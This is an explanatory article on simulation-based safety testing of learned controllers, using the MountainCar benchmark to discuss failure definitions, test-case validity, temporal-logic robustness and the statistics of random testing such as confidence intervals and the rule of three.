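# Simulation-based safety testing of learned controllers on benchmark tasks such as MountainCar

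## What is MountainCar, and what is being tested?

Simulation-based safety testing means running a control program many times in a computer model of its surroundings to find the conditions under which it fails and measure how often they arise. It matters most for programs learned through training rather than written by hand. In reinforcement learning, a training procedure adjusts a function, usually a neural network, by trial and error until its actions earn a high total numerical reward. The trained network is a long list of numbers, and an engineer cannot tell where it will fail by reading them. Researchers develop and compare testing methods on small simulated tasks, and MountainCar is among the smallest.

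In MountainCar, a car starts near the bottom of a valley and must reach a flag on top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car has to back up the left slope and use the speed it gains rolling down to climb the right one. It may need to do this more than once. The state consists of two numbers, the car's position and velocity.

MountainCar comes from Andrew Moore's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Efficient memory-based learning for robot control* (1990), which proposed a robot learner that starts with no model of its own dynamics, stores every experience, and predicts the effect of an action from the closest experience in memory. Today's standard implementation is in Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym library. *Gymnasium* (2024) presents the library as a common interface that lets any training algorithm run on any task. Researchers still use MountainCar,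 mainly because the reward gives a learner no guidance until the car first reaches the flag. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) found that without the part that rewards exploration, their agent did not reach the goal in its tenth episode, although a policy of random actions did.

### The two versions

Gymnasium includes two versions of the task, one with discrete actions (Farama Foundation, *Mountain Car*) and one with continuous actions (Farama Foundation, *Mountain Car Continuous*). The numbers below come from those two descriptions, except for the "solved" thresholds, which come from OpenAI Gym's *Leaderboard*, a community wiki.

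| | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | push left, coast, push right | any force from −1 to 1 |
| Engine constant | 0.001 | 0.0015 |
| Gravity constant | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Position range | −1.2 to 0.6 | −1.2 to 0.6 |
| Velocity range | −0.07 to 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.07 |
| Start | uniform between −0.6 and −0.4, at rest | uniform between −0.6 and −0.4, at rest |
| Reward | −1 per step | −0.1 × action² per step, +100 at the flag |
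| Flag | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Step limit | 200 | 999 |
| "Solved" | average of −110 over 100 consecutive runs | average of 90 over 100 consecutive runs |

In the discrete version, the total reward is minus the number of steps, so "solved" means reaching the flag in 110 steps on average. In the continuous version, each step is penalized in proportion to the square of the action. A car that reaches the flag scores above 90 only if its squared actions add up to less than 100, the total for 100 steps at full throttle. A car that never moves scores zero, and one that drives at full throttle for 999 steps without reaching the flag scores about −100. OpenAI Gym's *MountainCarContinuous v0* warns that an agent which does not find the flag early will therefore learn to stand still. That older description also puts the flag at 0.5 and the left-hand limit at −1, and only suggests a step limit. A test result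 therefore means little unless the tester says which version produced it.

Reaching the "solved" mark is very weak evidence that a controller is safe. Suppose a controller reaches the flag in 109 steps on 99 runs and never reaches it on the hundredth. Its average is −109.9, so it has solved the discrete task despite failing one run in a hundred. Gymnasium's task descriptions do not list a "solved" mark, although the Farama Foundation's *Register and Make* describes a setting for a reward threshold.

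### Why full throttle cannot climb the hill

At each step of the continuous version, the simulator computes:

new velocity = velocity + 0.0015 × action − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

new position = position + new velocity

It then clips both to their ranges. A car that hits the left wall loses all its speed.

The cosine is the slope of the valley. It is zero at the lowest point, position −0.524, and positive from there up to the flag, so gravity slows a car moving right. The slope is steepest at position 0, where the cosine is 1 and gravity reduces the car's speed by 0.0025 per step. The engine can add at most 0.0015 per step. The two balance at position −0.309, where the cosine is 0.0015/0.0025 = 0.6. Between there and +0.309, a car moving right at full throttle loses speed on every step.

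Here are three steps at full throttle (action = 1), from rest at −0.5:

| Step | Position before | Gravity's share | Velocity after | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.500000 | −0.000177 | 0.001323 | −0.498677 |
| 2 | −0.498677 | −0.000187 | 0.002636 | −0.496040 |
| 3 | −0.496040 | −0.000206 | 0.003930 | −0.492110 |

The car is speeding up, but gravity's share grows with every step. Could it gather enough speed before −0.309 to coast through the steep stretch? An energy calculation settles this. While the throttle stays fully open to the right, the quantity

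velocity²/2 + (0.0025/3) × sin(3 × position) − 0.0015 × position

stays nearly constant. A car at rest at the bottom of the valley has −0.000048 of it, and getting past +0.309 takes 0.000203. That car stalls near position −0.05 and rolls back. The most favourable standard start, −0.6, gets it only to about 0.09. From rest, full throttle succeeds only if the car begins at about −0.65 or further left, and backing up the left slope is how it gets there.

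A one-line rule can solve MountainCar: always push in the direction the car is already moving. In Kundu (2026), *Same Fix, Different Weights*, this rule reached the flag in all 1,024 runs of the discrete version, while a network that always pushed right never reached it. Kundu then gave the failing network's weights to the language model Claude Opus 5.5, which proposed repairs without being able to test them. Of its five repaired networks, one succeeded in every run and the other four each failed once in 1,024 runs. In the failing run, the car first reversed, hit the left wall, lost its speed and ran out of time. A tester who tried one of those four networks on 100 random starts would have about a 91% chance of seeing no failures.

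### The parts of a test

The *controller* (also called the agent or the policy) is the trained function under test, which maps the observed position and velocity to an action at each step. An *episode*, or run, is one attempt, from the starting state to the flag, a failure or the step limit. A *test case* is everything the tester fixes before the run begins. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a starting state plus a key that determines all later randomness in the simulator, so that the same controller always produces the same run. Standard MountainCar has no randomness after the start, so the tester only has to fix the starting position and velocity.

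The *failure event* is the condition the tester counts as a failure, and the *oracle* is the rule or program that checks a finished run for it. Kundu's oracle passed a run if the car reached the flag within 200 steps. Other testers use different thresholds, such as a total reward of 90.

A failure counts against a controller only if the test case is *valid*, meaning that some controller could pass it. Betten and colleagues call such a case solvable, and confirm this by finding at least one policy that passes. Kundu's failing run meets this standard, since the push-with-the-motion rule reached the flag from the same start. Testers do not always apply the standard carefully. A start at the valley bottom with zero velocity is valid, since it lies inside MountainCar's own starting range and a competent controller passes it. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) nevertheless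 gives this start as an example of the invalid inputs it tries to avoid by holding the car's initial velocity fixed.

The last term is the *operating distribution*, the assumed probability of each test case. A controller's failure rate is defined only for a given operating distribution. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) tested a continuous MountainCar controller that other researchers had proved would earn a reward above 90 whenever the car started at rest between positions −0.59 and −0.4. Its failure rate over those starts is zero. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random initial velocity, the controller failed in 1.6 of every 100,000 runs.

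### What a tester can vary

The starting state is the easiest thing to change, because Gymnasium accepts new bounds for it at the start of each run. A tester can also change the physics. If gravity increases by a tenth, the position beyond which it exceeds the engine's full force moves from −0.309 to −0.331, so a controller trained on the old value has a slightly longer stretch to cross on momentum. Such changes can make a test case invalid. For example, if the engine constant is zero, no controller can reach the flag from the valley floor.

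Disturbances during the run enlarge the problem much more. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a test as a sequence of disturbances and assigns each sequence a probability. A random nudge to the car's velocity at every step would turn a test case of two numbers into one of about a thousand. In a rocket-landing task, Sinha and colleagues needed 100 numbers to describe the wind gusts during descent.

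The tester can also corrupt the controller's observations without changing the car or the hill. A talk at JuliaCon (2025) used the example of two aircraft on a collision course, where a series of observation errors misleads the collision-avoidance controller and the aircraft crash. The MountainCar equivalent is a faulty velocity sensor. Near the top of each swing, the true velocity is close to zero, so a small error can flip the sign of the reading, and a controller following the push-with-the-motion rule then pushes the wrong way.

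### Three different questions

Most testing methods need a *safety score* and a *threshold*. The score measures how well a run went, with higher values safer, and a run counts as a failure if its score is at or below the threshold. Sinha and colleagues write f(x) for the score of test case x and γ for the threshold. In their MountainCar experiment, f(x) is the total reward and γ is 90.

*Falsification* is the search for any x with f(x) ≤ γ. The search stops at the first such test case, which gives the engineer a concrete run to replay and study. Falsification does not measure how likely that run is to happen in practice.

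*Failure-probability estimation* supplies the missing number. If X is a test case drawn at random from the operating distribution, the quantity of interest is

p = P(f(X) ≤ γ).

Corso and colleagues consider this figure important for acceptance and certification, and falsification useful for discovering unknown failure modes. They also describe an intermediate task, which is to find the most probable failing test case.

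*Formal verification* tries to prove that f(x) > γ for every x in a stated set. A single failing run in the set disproves the claim, but no number of passing runs can prove it if the set is infinite. The proof needs a mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings, whereas the other two methods can treat both as a black box that accepts a test case and returns a result. Corso and colleagues note that verification often scales poorly to large problems because it has to consider every possible execution.

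*Algorithms for Validation*, a new textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, uses much the same division, covering falsification and failure-probability estimation before formal methods. Which question deserves the effort is debatable. Sinha and colleagues favour estimation because, in a setting like city driving, it is trivial to show that some failure exists, and a yes or no answer cannot separate a good system from a bad one. Their case is persuasive for comparing finished systems, but it depends on a believable operating distribution, and they acknowledge that a gap between the assumed and real distributions could cause overconfidence. A developer who is still fixing bugs can use a failing run without knowing how probable it was.

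### Why use a toy?

The Farama Foundation's *Classic Control* counts MountainCar among the easier Gymnasium tasks, and nobody's safety depends on it. It is useful to testers because the simulation is fast enough to measure a controller's failure rate directly. Each simulated step takes only a cosine and a few additions, so Sinha and colleagues could run their controller 50 million times and establish a failure rate of 1.6 in 100,000. That is about 800 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within a few percent. They could then check how close faster methods came to this rate using a small fraction of the runs.

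This is rarely possible for larger tasks. In the same study, one run of CarRacing, a driving task in which the controller sees only images, took up to a minute. At that speed, 50 million runs would take one processor 95 years. The researchers stopped at 2 million runs, and even their reference value for the failure rate remained noticeably uncertain.

Because a MountainCar start has only two dimensions, position and velocity, Sinha and colleagues could plot the safety score directly against both. The failures formed an extremely irregular region among mostly safe starts. For problems with 24 or 100 dimensions, they had to project the failures onto two dimensions to view them.

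## What counts as a failure?

Standard MountainCar contains no hazards. The simulator caps the car's speed at 0.07, and if the car rolls into the left border at −1.2, it stops and the run continues. The worst outcome is running out of time before reaching the goal. Researchers who test a MountainCar controller for safety therefore have to choose their own failure event, and their choices differ so much that the same run can pass one test and fail another.

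### Deadlines and rewards

The simplest definition of failure is missing a deadline. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* counts a run as a crash if the car doesn't get past position 0.5 within 200 steps. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also allows 200 steps and calls a missed deadline a safety failure. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) calls the car safe if it reaches 0.45 within 110 steps. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) allows only 66 steps.

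Ruchkin and colleagues' 110-step limit is stricter than the discrete task's "solved" threshold because it applies to every run instead of to an average.

Sinha and colleagues set the threshold at a total reward of 90. This reward depends on both reaching the flag and fuel use, which can produce odd results. A car that reaches the flag in 101 steps at full throttle scores 89.9 and fails, while one that takes 200 steps at half throttle scores 95 and passes.

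### Added hazards

Other researchers add something for the car to avoid. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) needed dangerous events to build a monitor that predicts them. They made crossing the left border end the run with a reward of −200, and treated the crossing as an irrecoverable state that could damage the car. Of the 2,200 runs they collected to train the monitor, 279 (about 13%) crossed the border.

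In the standard simulator, the same cars would have stopped at the border and then continued. A car at rest there is high on the left slope and can reach the flag with full throttle to the right if enough steps remain. The 13% therefore measures how often the controller backs up too far, which only delays the car in the unmodified task.

Speed limits are another common addition. Zhou and Li require the car to stay below 0.04 whenever it is within 0.1 of either edge of the track, in case there is a cliff on the other side. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) requires the velocity to stay between −0.04 and 0.04 throughout, and the car to either reach the goal soon or stay near its starting point.

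Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, set the limit at 0.06 but allow some steps to exceed it. Each step above 0.06 adds one penalty point, and training aims to keep the expected total below a set amount. A fast step is therefore acceptable if the average total is low enough. A tester who wants to pass or fail each run has to add a rule, such as "no step above 0.06".

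### Signal temporal logic

Some requirements depend on the order of events, for example that the car must stay slow until it passes a certain point. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. It combines simple comparisons, such as "velocity is below 0.055", using "and", "or", "not", "always", "eventually" and "until".

Each formula also has a *robustness value*, a number that measures how comfortably a run satisfies it. Positive means satisfied and negative means violated, so robustness can serve directly as a safety score with a threshold of zero. The tester computes it from the inside out:

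| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| velocity < 0.055 | 0.055 − velocity |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value over the time range |
| eventually A | the largest value over the time range |

Yancosek and Baheri (2024), in *BEACON*, use this formula for MountainCar:

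(velocity < 0.055) until (position > 0.1)

An invented run of 108 steps illustrates how it works. The numbers are roughly consistent with the physics of the continuous version, but they did not come from a simulator. The car starts at rest and uses full throttle throughout. It moves a little to the right, reverses up the left slope and then drives toward the flag.

| Step | Position | Velocity | 0.055 − velocity | Position − 0.1 |
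|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.055 | −0.60 |
| 58 | −0.60 | −0.053 | 0.108 | −0.70 |
| 73 | −1.03 | 0 | 0.055 | −1.13 |
| 93 | −0.30 | 0.058 | −0.003 | −0.40 |
| 101 | 0.14 | 0.052 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| 108 | 0.502 | 0.053 | 0.002 | 0.402 |

For "until", the tester treats each step in turn as the moment when the car has got past 0.1. The value for that step is the smaller of the position margin at that step and the worst speed margin up to then. The robustness of the run is the largest of these values.

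At step 101 the position margin is 0.04, but the worst speed margin so far is −0.003, from step 93. The value for step 101 is the smaller of the two, −0.003. Later steps give the same value, and earlier ones give a lower value because the car has not yet reached position 0.1. The robustness of the run is the highest of these values, −0.003, which means that the car broke the speed limit by 0.003. If its speed had peaked at 0.053, the robustness would have been +0.002.

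Robustness is more useful to a tester than a pass or fail because it distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable pass. Its weakness here is that it compares positions with velocities. A car that never moves from −0.5 has a speed margin of 0.055 and a position margin of −0.6 at every step, so its robustness is −0.6. That is 200 times worse than the speeding in the invented run. A search for the lowest robustness will therefore tend to find cars that get stuck, even if the tester is mainly interested in speed. Rescaling the two margins would reduce the problem.

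Yancosek and Baheri's formula also limits only rightward speed. A car rolling left has a negative velocity, which is always below 0.055.

Their other requirement is that the car's speed must stay below 0.0735 when its position is below −1.1 or above 0.5. The printed formula does not match the explanation in the text. It reads "always (near an edge *and* slow)", which every run violates immediately because the car starts in the middle of the valley. The intended meaning is "always (*if* near an edge, *then* slow)". The printed formula would have given a violation rate of 100%, but Yancosek and Baheri report rates between 52% and 87% on MountainCar, so their program presumably checked the intended version.

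The car cannot violate even that version in the standard simulator, which caps its speed at 0.07. Yancosek and Baheri made violations possible by varying the cap from 0.04 to 0.075, but only caps above 0.0735, about 4% of that range, allow one. About 43% of the range lies below 0.055, the speed limit in the "until" formula. With those caps, the car can violate the formula only by failing to get past position 0.1.

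### Ten verdicts on one run

The invented run reaches the flag on step 108. Its squared actions add up to 108, so its total reward is 100 − 10.8 = 89.2. Here is how it fares under each definition:

| Requirement | Used by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flag within 200 steps | He and colleagues | pass |
| Reach the flag within 110 steps | Ruchkin and colleagues | pass |
| Reach the flag within 66 steps | Zhou and Li | fail |
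| Earn a total reward above 90 | Sinha and colleagues | fail (89.2) |
| Never cross the left border | Zolfagharian and colleagues | pass (leftmost point −1.03) |
| Never exceed a speed of 0.06 | adapted from Ma and colleagues | pass (peak 0.058) |
| Stay below 0.04 within 0.1 of either edge | Zhou and Li | fail (0.053 at position 0.502) |
| Keep velocity between −0.04 and 0.04 | Shahrooei and colleagues | fail |
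| Keep velocity below 0.055 until past 0.1 | Yancosek and Baheri | fail (−0.003) |
| Stay below 0.0735 near the edges | Yancosek and Baheri | pass |

The run passes under five definitions of failure and fails under five, so a failure rate for a MountainCar controller cannot be interpreted without knowing which definition was used. Small changes in the run can also change the result. With 99 steps at full throttle instead of 108, it would have scored 90.1 and passed the reward test.

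### Performance and safety

These definitions mix two kinds of failure. A performance failure means the car did not do its job, which is to reach the flag in time. A safety violation means the car did something it should never do, such as going too fast near a cliff. A parked car fails only on performance, because it never reaches the flag but also never exceeds a speed limit.

Zhou and Li measured the trade-off between the probability of breaking a speed rule and the number of steps taken. They trained policies to imitate an expert driver while keeping that probability below a chosen limit. They calculated the probability from a model built on sampled data, and measured the number of steps over 5,000 runs in the simulator.

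| Policy | Probability of breaking the speed rule | Average steps to the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.2% | 54 |
| Limit of 50% | 47.2% | 55 |
| Limit of 40% | 29.3% | 61 |
| Limit of 30% | 18.9% | 64 |
| Limit of 20% | 4.9% | never arrived within 66 |
| Safest policy | 0% | never arrived |

On MountainCar, the safest policy stayed at the bottom of the valley. The step counts for this task are about half the 110 that OpenAI Gym's wiki required, so they may not be comparable with those in other studies. The pattern was similar on CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. The safety rule forbade the pole from tilting far while the cart was far from the centre. The safest policy let the pole drop straight away, after 8 steps on average, and never broke the rule.

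Many studies use safety terms for both kinds of failure. Ruchkin and colleagues call a car "safe" if it arrives on time. In the same study, they call an underwater vehicle "safe" if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, which is much closer to the everyday meaning. They do point out that the first property is about what eventually happens and the second is about what always holds.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses the word "crash" for several kinds of failure, which vary by task. On MountainCar, a car that stands still counts as a crash. On BipedalWalker, a task with a two-legged robot, a crash means falling over within 300 steps, so a robot that stands still passes. In CARLA, a driving simulator, a car crashes if it collides with something or fails to reach its destination within 200 steps. Waiting too long at a junction would therefore count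 as a crash, just as hitting another vehicle would.

Researchers also disagree about which events in a single task are unsafe. On CartPole, He and colleagues count a failure if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Zolfagharian and colleagues consider only the cart's position. A controller that always drops the pole near the centre would fail every run under the first definition and none under the second.

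In MountainCar, a missed deadline isn't dangerous, as it would be if the car had to clear a railway crossing before a train arrived. When a study reports that a MountainCar controller "crashes" in 1% of runs, it usually means that the car was late in those runs. Counting late runs is still a good way to compare testing methods, since a late run can be as rare and as hard to find as a dangerous one, but it is weak evidence about how a method would handle real hazards.

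### Was there a better way to drive?

A run can also arrive on time and break no rule, yet be worse than it needed to be. He and colleagues call this an *optimality bug*. Nobody usually knows the best possible reward for a given start, so their method, DELTA, compares the tested controller with a second one, the *challenger*. It works in three steps:

1. DELTA tests the controller for two hours in search of safety failures, and records every run.
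2. It trains the challenger on those recordings alone, without any new simulation.
3. It runs both controllers from the same starts and reports an optimality bug whenever the challenger earns more reward.

MountainCar deducts one point for each step, so the challenger has to reach the flag only one step sooner than the tested controller. If the challenger took 107 steps from the start of the invented run, that run would contain an optimality bug.

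DELTA found an average of 167 safety failures and 3,752 optimality bugs per repetition on MountainCar, across five repetitions. Many of the optimality bugs may reflect trivial differences. The tested controller's average reward over 100 runs was −129.8 and the challengers' was −128.2, a difference of less than two steps and within the margin of error. Two equally good controllers whose results differ by a step or so will each beat the other on many starts, and with a winning margin of zero, every start the challenger wins counts as a bug. Users can require a larger margin, such as ten steps, but He and colleagues used zero in all their experiments.

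The count also depends heavily on how the challenger was trained. Three training methods gave 1,243, 2,144 and 3,752 bugs. The challengers with the best average reward, −126.6, did not find the most bugs. The bugs were also heavily clustered. When He and colleagues divided the range of each starting variable into 100 intervals, the 3,752 bugs fell into only about 58 of the resulting cells.

The tested controller may be far from optimal even if the challenger never wins, because the challenger learns only from the tested controller's own runs and may never see a better way to drive. He et al. therefore go too far in arguing that the absence of wins confirms that the controller is close to optimal. A win is much firmer evidence, because it proves that a better run from that start exists. If the tested controller ran out of time while the challenger reached the flag, the win also proves that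 the test was passable.

### Could any controller have passed?

Whether a test case is valid depends on the failure definition as well as on the starting state. For example, the car needs a certain speed to get over the hill, so a test that counts exceeding a lower speed as a failure would be invalid.

Let E be the engine constant and G the gravity constant, and let c be the position where cos(3c) = E/G. Between −c and c, gravity is stronger than the engine. Even at full throttle, the car must therefore enter this stretch with a speed v of at least

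v²/2 = (2G/3) × sin(3c) − 2 × E × c.

This gives approximately the following minimum speeds:

| Settings | E | G | Start of the steep stretch | Minimum speed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous version | 0.0015 | 0.0025 | −0.309 | 0.028 |
| Discrete version | 0.001 | 0.0025 | −0.386 | 0.039 |
| Discrete version, stronger gravity | 0.001 | 0.003 | −0.410 | 0.046 |
| Continuous version, weaker engine | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | −0.456 | 0.049 |

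The car can easily reach the flag within a speed limit of 0.04 in the continuous version, but only barely in the discrete one. Ma and colleagues raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003 to test whether their controller would still stay within the limit of 0.06. The table suggests that this was a fair test, because the car can still reach the flag without going much faster than 0.046.

The last row matters for Shahrooei and colleagues, who let the engine constant fall as low as 0.0005. At that setting, no controller can reach the flag without breaking their limit of 0.04. The test case is valid only because their specification also accepts a car that stays near its starting point. If they had required the car to reach the flag, every run at that setting would have failed.

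Such calculations are rarely possible on larger tasks. A CARLA test case consists of 66 numbers, and nobody can write a formula for which combinations are passable. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* therefore uses a second policy for each task, a separately trained network with a low failure rate under random testing. It counts a controller's failure only if this network passes the same test.

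In a simulator without randomness, one success by the second policy proves that the test case is valid. If both policies fail, the test may be impossible or just too hard for both. The study discards these cases, so it may miss real failures but will not count an impossible test as a controller failure. The loss could be serious if the two networks have similar weaknesses, because the discarded cases would then include some of the hardest valid ones. On MountainCar, a tester can reduce this risk with little effort by also trying the push-with-the-motion rule, which never failed in Kundu's runs, on those cases.

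The same study also takes the precaution of fixing the initial velocity, to avoid starting the car at rest at the valley bottom. This is harder to justify, because the 2026 Prior Random Testing study treats nearly the same start as the hardest one a controller can still solve.

The standard task supports the second view, since about one in ten of its runs begins within 0.01 of the valley bottom. A car at rest there has the least possible energy, which makes the start hard but not impossible.

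Holding the starting velocity constant does not solve the supposed problem. If the velocity is zero, the tester can still produce the unwanted start by changing the position alone. If it is not zero, the car is already rolling when each run begins, so none of the results come from a standard start.

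## What do random test runs show, and what does zero failures mean?

Once a tester has chosen a failure event and an operating distribution, the simplest way to estimate the failure rate is to draw test cases at random from that distribution, run the controller on each, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. This method, called random testing or naive Monte Carlo, requires no knowledge of how the controller works, and the error of its estimate is easy to calculate.

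### How large is the error?

Score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the average score is p. A failing run lies 1 − p above that average and a passing run lies p below it, so the variance of a single score is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

For N independent runs the variances add up to Np(1 − p). Dividing the total by N to get the estimate divides its variance by N², which leaves p(1 − p)/N. The standard error is the square root of this. What matters for a rare failure is the error as a fraction of p itself:

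relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(pN)).

Sinha and colleagues use the same expression without the square root, as a relative mean-square error.

When p is small, 1 − p is nearly 1, so the relative error is about 1/√(pN), where pN is the expected number of failures. A hundred failures give an error of 10%, and four give 50%, regardless of how many runs pass.

The controller that Sinha and colleagues tested failed in 1.6 of every 100,000 runs. This is how random testing would do on it:

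| Runs | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0016 | 99.84% | 2,500% |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 85% | 250% |
| 100,000 | 1.6 | 20% | 79% |
| 1 million | 16 | 1 in 9 million | 25% |
| 6.25 million | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

The usual "solved" check uses the number of runs in the first row, and it would almost never reveal that this controller can fail. Even with 100,000 runs, there would be a one-in-five chance of seeing no failures.

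The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it averages out to p over many repetitions of the whole test, but no single test of 100 runs gives an estimate close to p for this controller. The estimate is zero more than 99.8% of the time. In the remaining cases it is at least 1%, which is over 600 times too high.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026), the Prior Random Testing study mentioned above, timed random testing on a desktop processor. At those speeds, the 6.25 million runs in the last row would take about eight hours on MountainCar and three weeks on a simulated humanoid robot.

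### Intervals for two published controllers

A standard error is a poor guide when there are few failures, because the possible counts are lopsided: a count can't fall below zero, but it can go well above its average. The usual remedy is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. For k failures in N runs, the 95% interval runs between two failure rates:

- the lower end is the rate at which k or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time
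- the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time.

Lin and colleagues' MountainCar controller failed 56 times in 100,000 random tests. The controller in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* failed on 11 of 1,000 random configurations (1.1%).

| Controller | Failures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 56 in 100,000 | 0.056% | 0.042% to 0.073% |
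| *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* | 11 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 0.55% to 1.96% |

The second controller's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly twice the reported rate. Later in the same study, random testing averaged 626,885 runs per 12-hour repetition and found distinct, valid failures in 0.91% of them. That rate is well within the interval, but it isn't strictly comparable to the earlier one because it excludes duplicates and any test that a second policy also failed.

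The first controller allows a similar check. If a controller fails in a fraction p of runs, the average wait for the first failure is 1/p runs, here about 1,790. Lin and colleagues repeated their search 20 times, and random testing needed 2,177 tests on average. The two averages are consistent, because the standard deviation of the wait is about equal to its mean, which gives a mean of 20 waits a standard error of about 400. A tester who ran 1,790 tests would still find no failure more than a third of the time, and 5% of searches would take more than 5,300 tests.

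### The rule of three

If N runs produce no failures, the estimated failure rate is zero, and putting that estimate into the formula gives a standard error of zero too. Neither number is believable, so it is more useful to ask how high the failure rate could be before zero failures in N runs would be surprising.

A controller with failure rate p passes N independent runs with probability (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

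(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so pN ≈ −ln(0.05) = 2.996. The upper bound is therefore about 3/N, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A hundred clean runs give a bound of about 3%, and 100,000 give about 0.003%. A controller with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of N runs.

Drug developers use the rule to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no trial patient had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's appearance in the medical literature back to 1975. The 3 applies only to 95% confidence. It becomes 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. For this reason, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the general formula for small trials.

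Turned around, the rule tells a tester how many clean runs a claim requires:

| Claimed failure rate | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| below 1.6 in 100,000 | about 187,000 | about 288,000 |
| below 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 461,000 |

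It is easy to require too few test runs. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues imagine a car company that considers one at-fault crash worse than losing 100 million miles of faultless driving. They point out that the company would need at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that its car is good enough. That is a bare minimum, because a car that averages one crash per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a crash. To be 95% confident that the car crashes less often than that, the company would need 300 million miles without a crash.

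Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand, using fewer than 300,000 episodes, and it fell once in 110,000 runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester would need about 330,000 runs, more than the training took. They then used random testing to look for the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies saved at different points in training. By the end, 36 of them had never fallen. All 36 had an estimated failure rate of zero, so the test could not show which was the most reliable.

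Published failure rates of 0% need the same care. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* reports a 0% failure rate under random testing for the policy that checks whether MountainCar tests are passable. If that figure also came from 1,000 runs, it is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, also report a violation probability of 0% for their CartPole and quadrotor controllers, but they specify that the true probability is at most 1%, with 99% confidence. By the formula above, 459 runs without a violation are enough to establish that bound.

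A tester can also plan to allow some failures. Showing a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 runs if none may fail, 473 if one may fail and 628 if two may. The tester has to choose the plan beforehand, because someone who plans for 299 clean runs, sees one failure and then continues to 473 has given the controller two chances to pass. A controller that fails 1% of the time would pass this procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

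### When the bound doesn't hold

The calculation multiplies probabilities, so it needs *independent draws*. Re-running standard MountainCar from the same start adds no information unless the controller chooses its actions at random. If a tester draws 1,000 starts and nudges each one very slightly 100 times, the resulting 100,000 runs provide little more information than 1,000 would. Zero failures would then justify a bound closer to 0.3% than to 0.003%.

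Repeating the whole test is one way to check for hidden dependence between runs. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, the share of runs that random testing counted as failures varied by 2.3% between the five repetitions, compared with about 1.3% expected if the runs were independent. With only five repetitions, the excess could be due to chance, but it is a reason to use a wider interval than the pooled count would give under independence.

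Lin and colleagues drew different test cases each time but used the same simulator seed for every run, to make the results repeatable. This is harmless on MountainCar because nothing random happens after the start. In a task with random wind, however, a fixed seed could give every run the same gusts, and the failure rate would then apply only to those gusts.

The bound also applies only to the *operating distribution* that produced the tests. Lin and colleagues' starts range over positions from −1 to 0 and velocities from −0.05 to 0.05, while the standard task always starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4. Their 0.056% failure rate is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate on the standard task. Suppose all the failures lie in one rectangle around the valley bottom and zero velocity, 0.01 wide in position and 0.0056 wide in velocity. If the starts are spread evenly, that rectangle holds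 0.056% of them. But it covers a twentieth of the standard starting positions, so the same controller would fail 5% of standard runs. If the rectangle were moved to slightly higher velocities, so that it no longer included zero, the controller would never fail a standard run.

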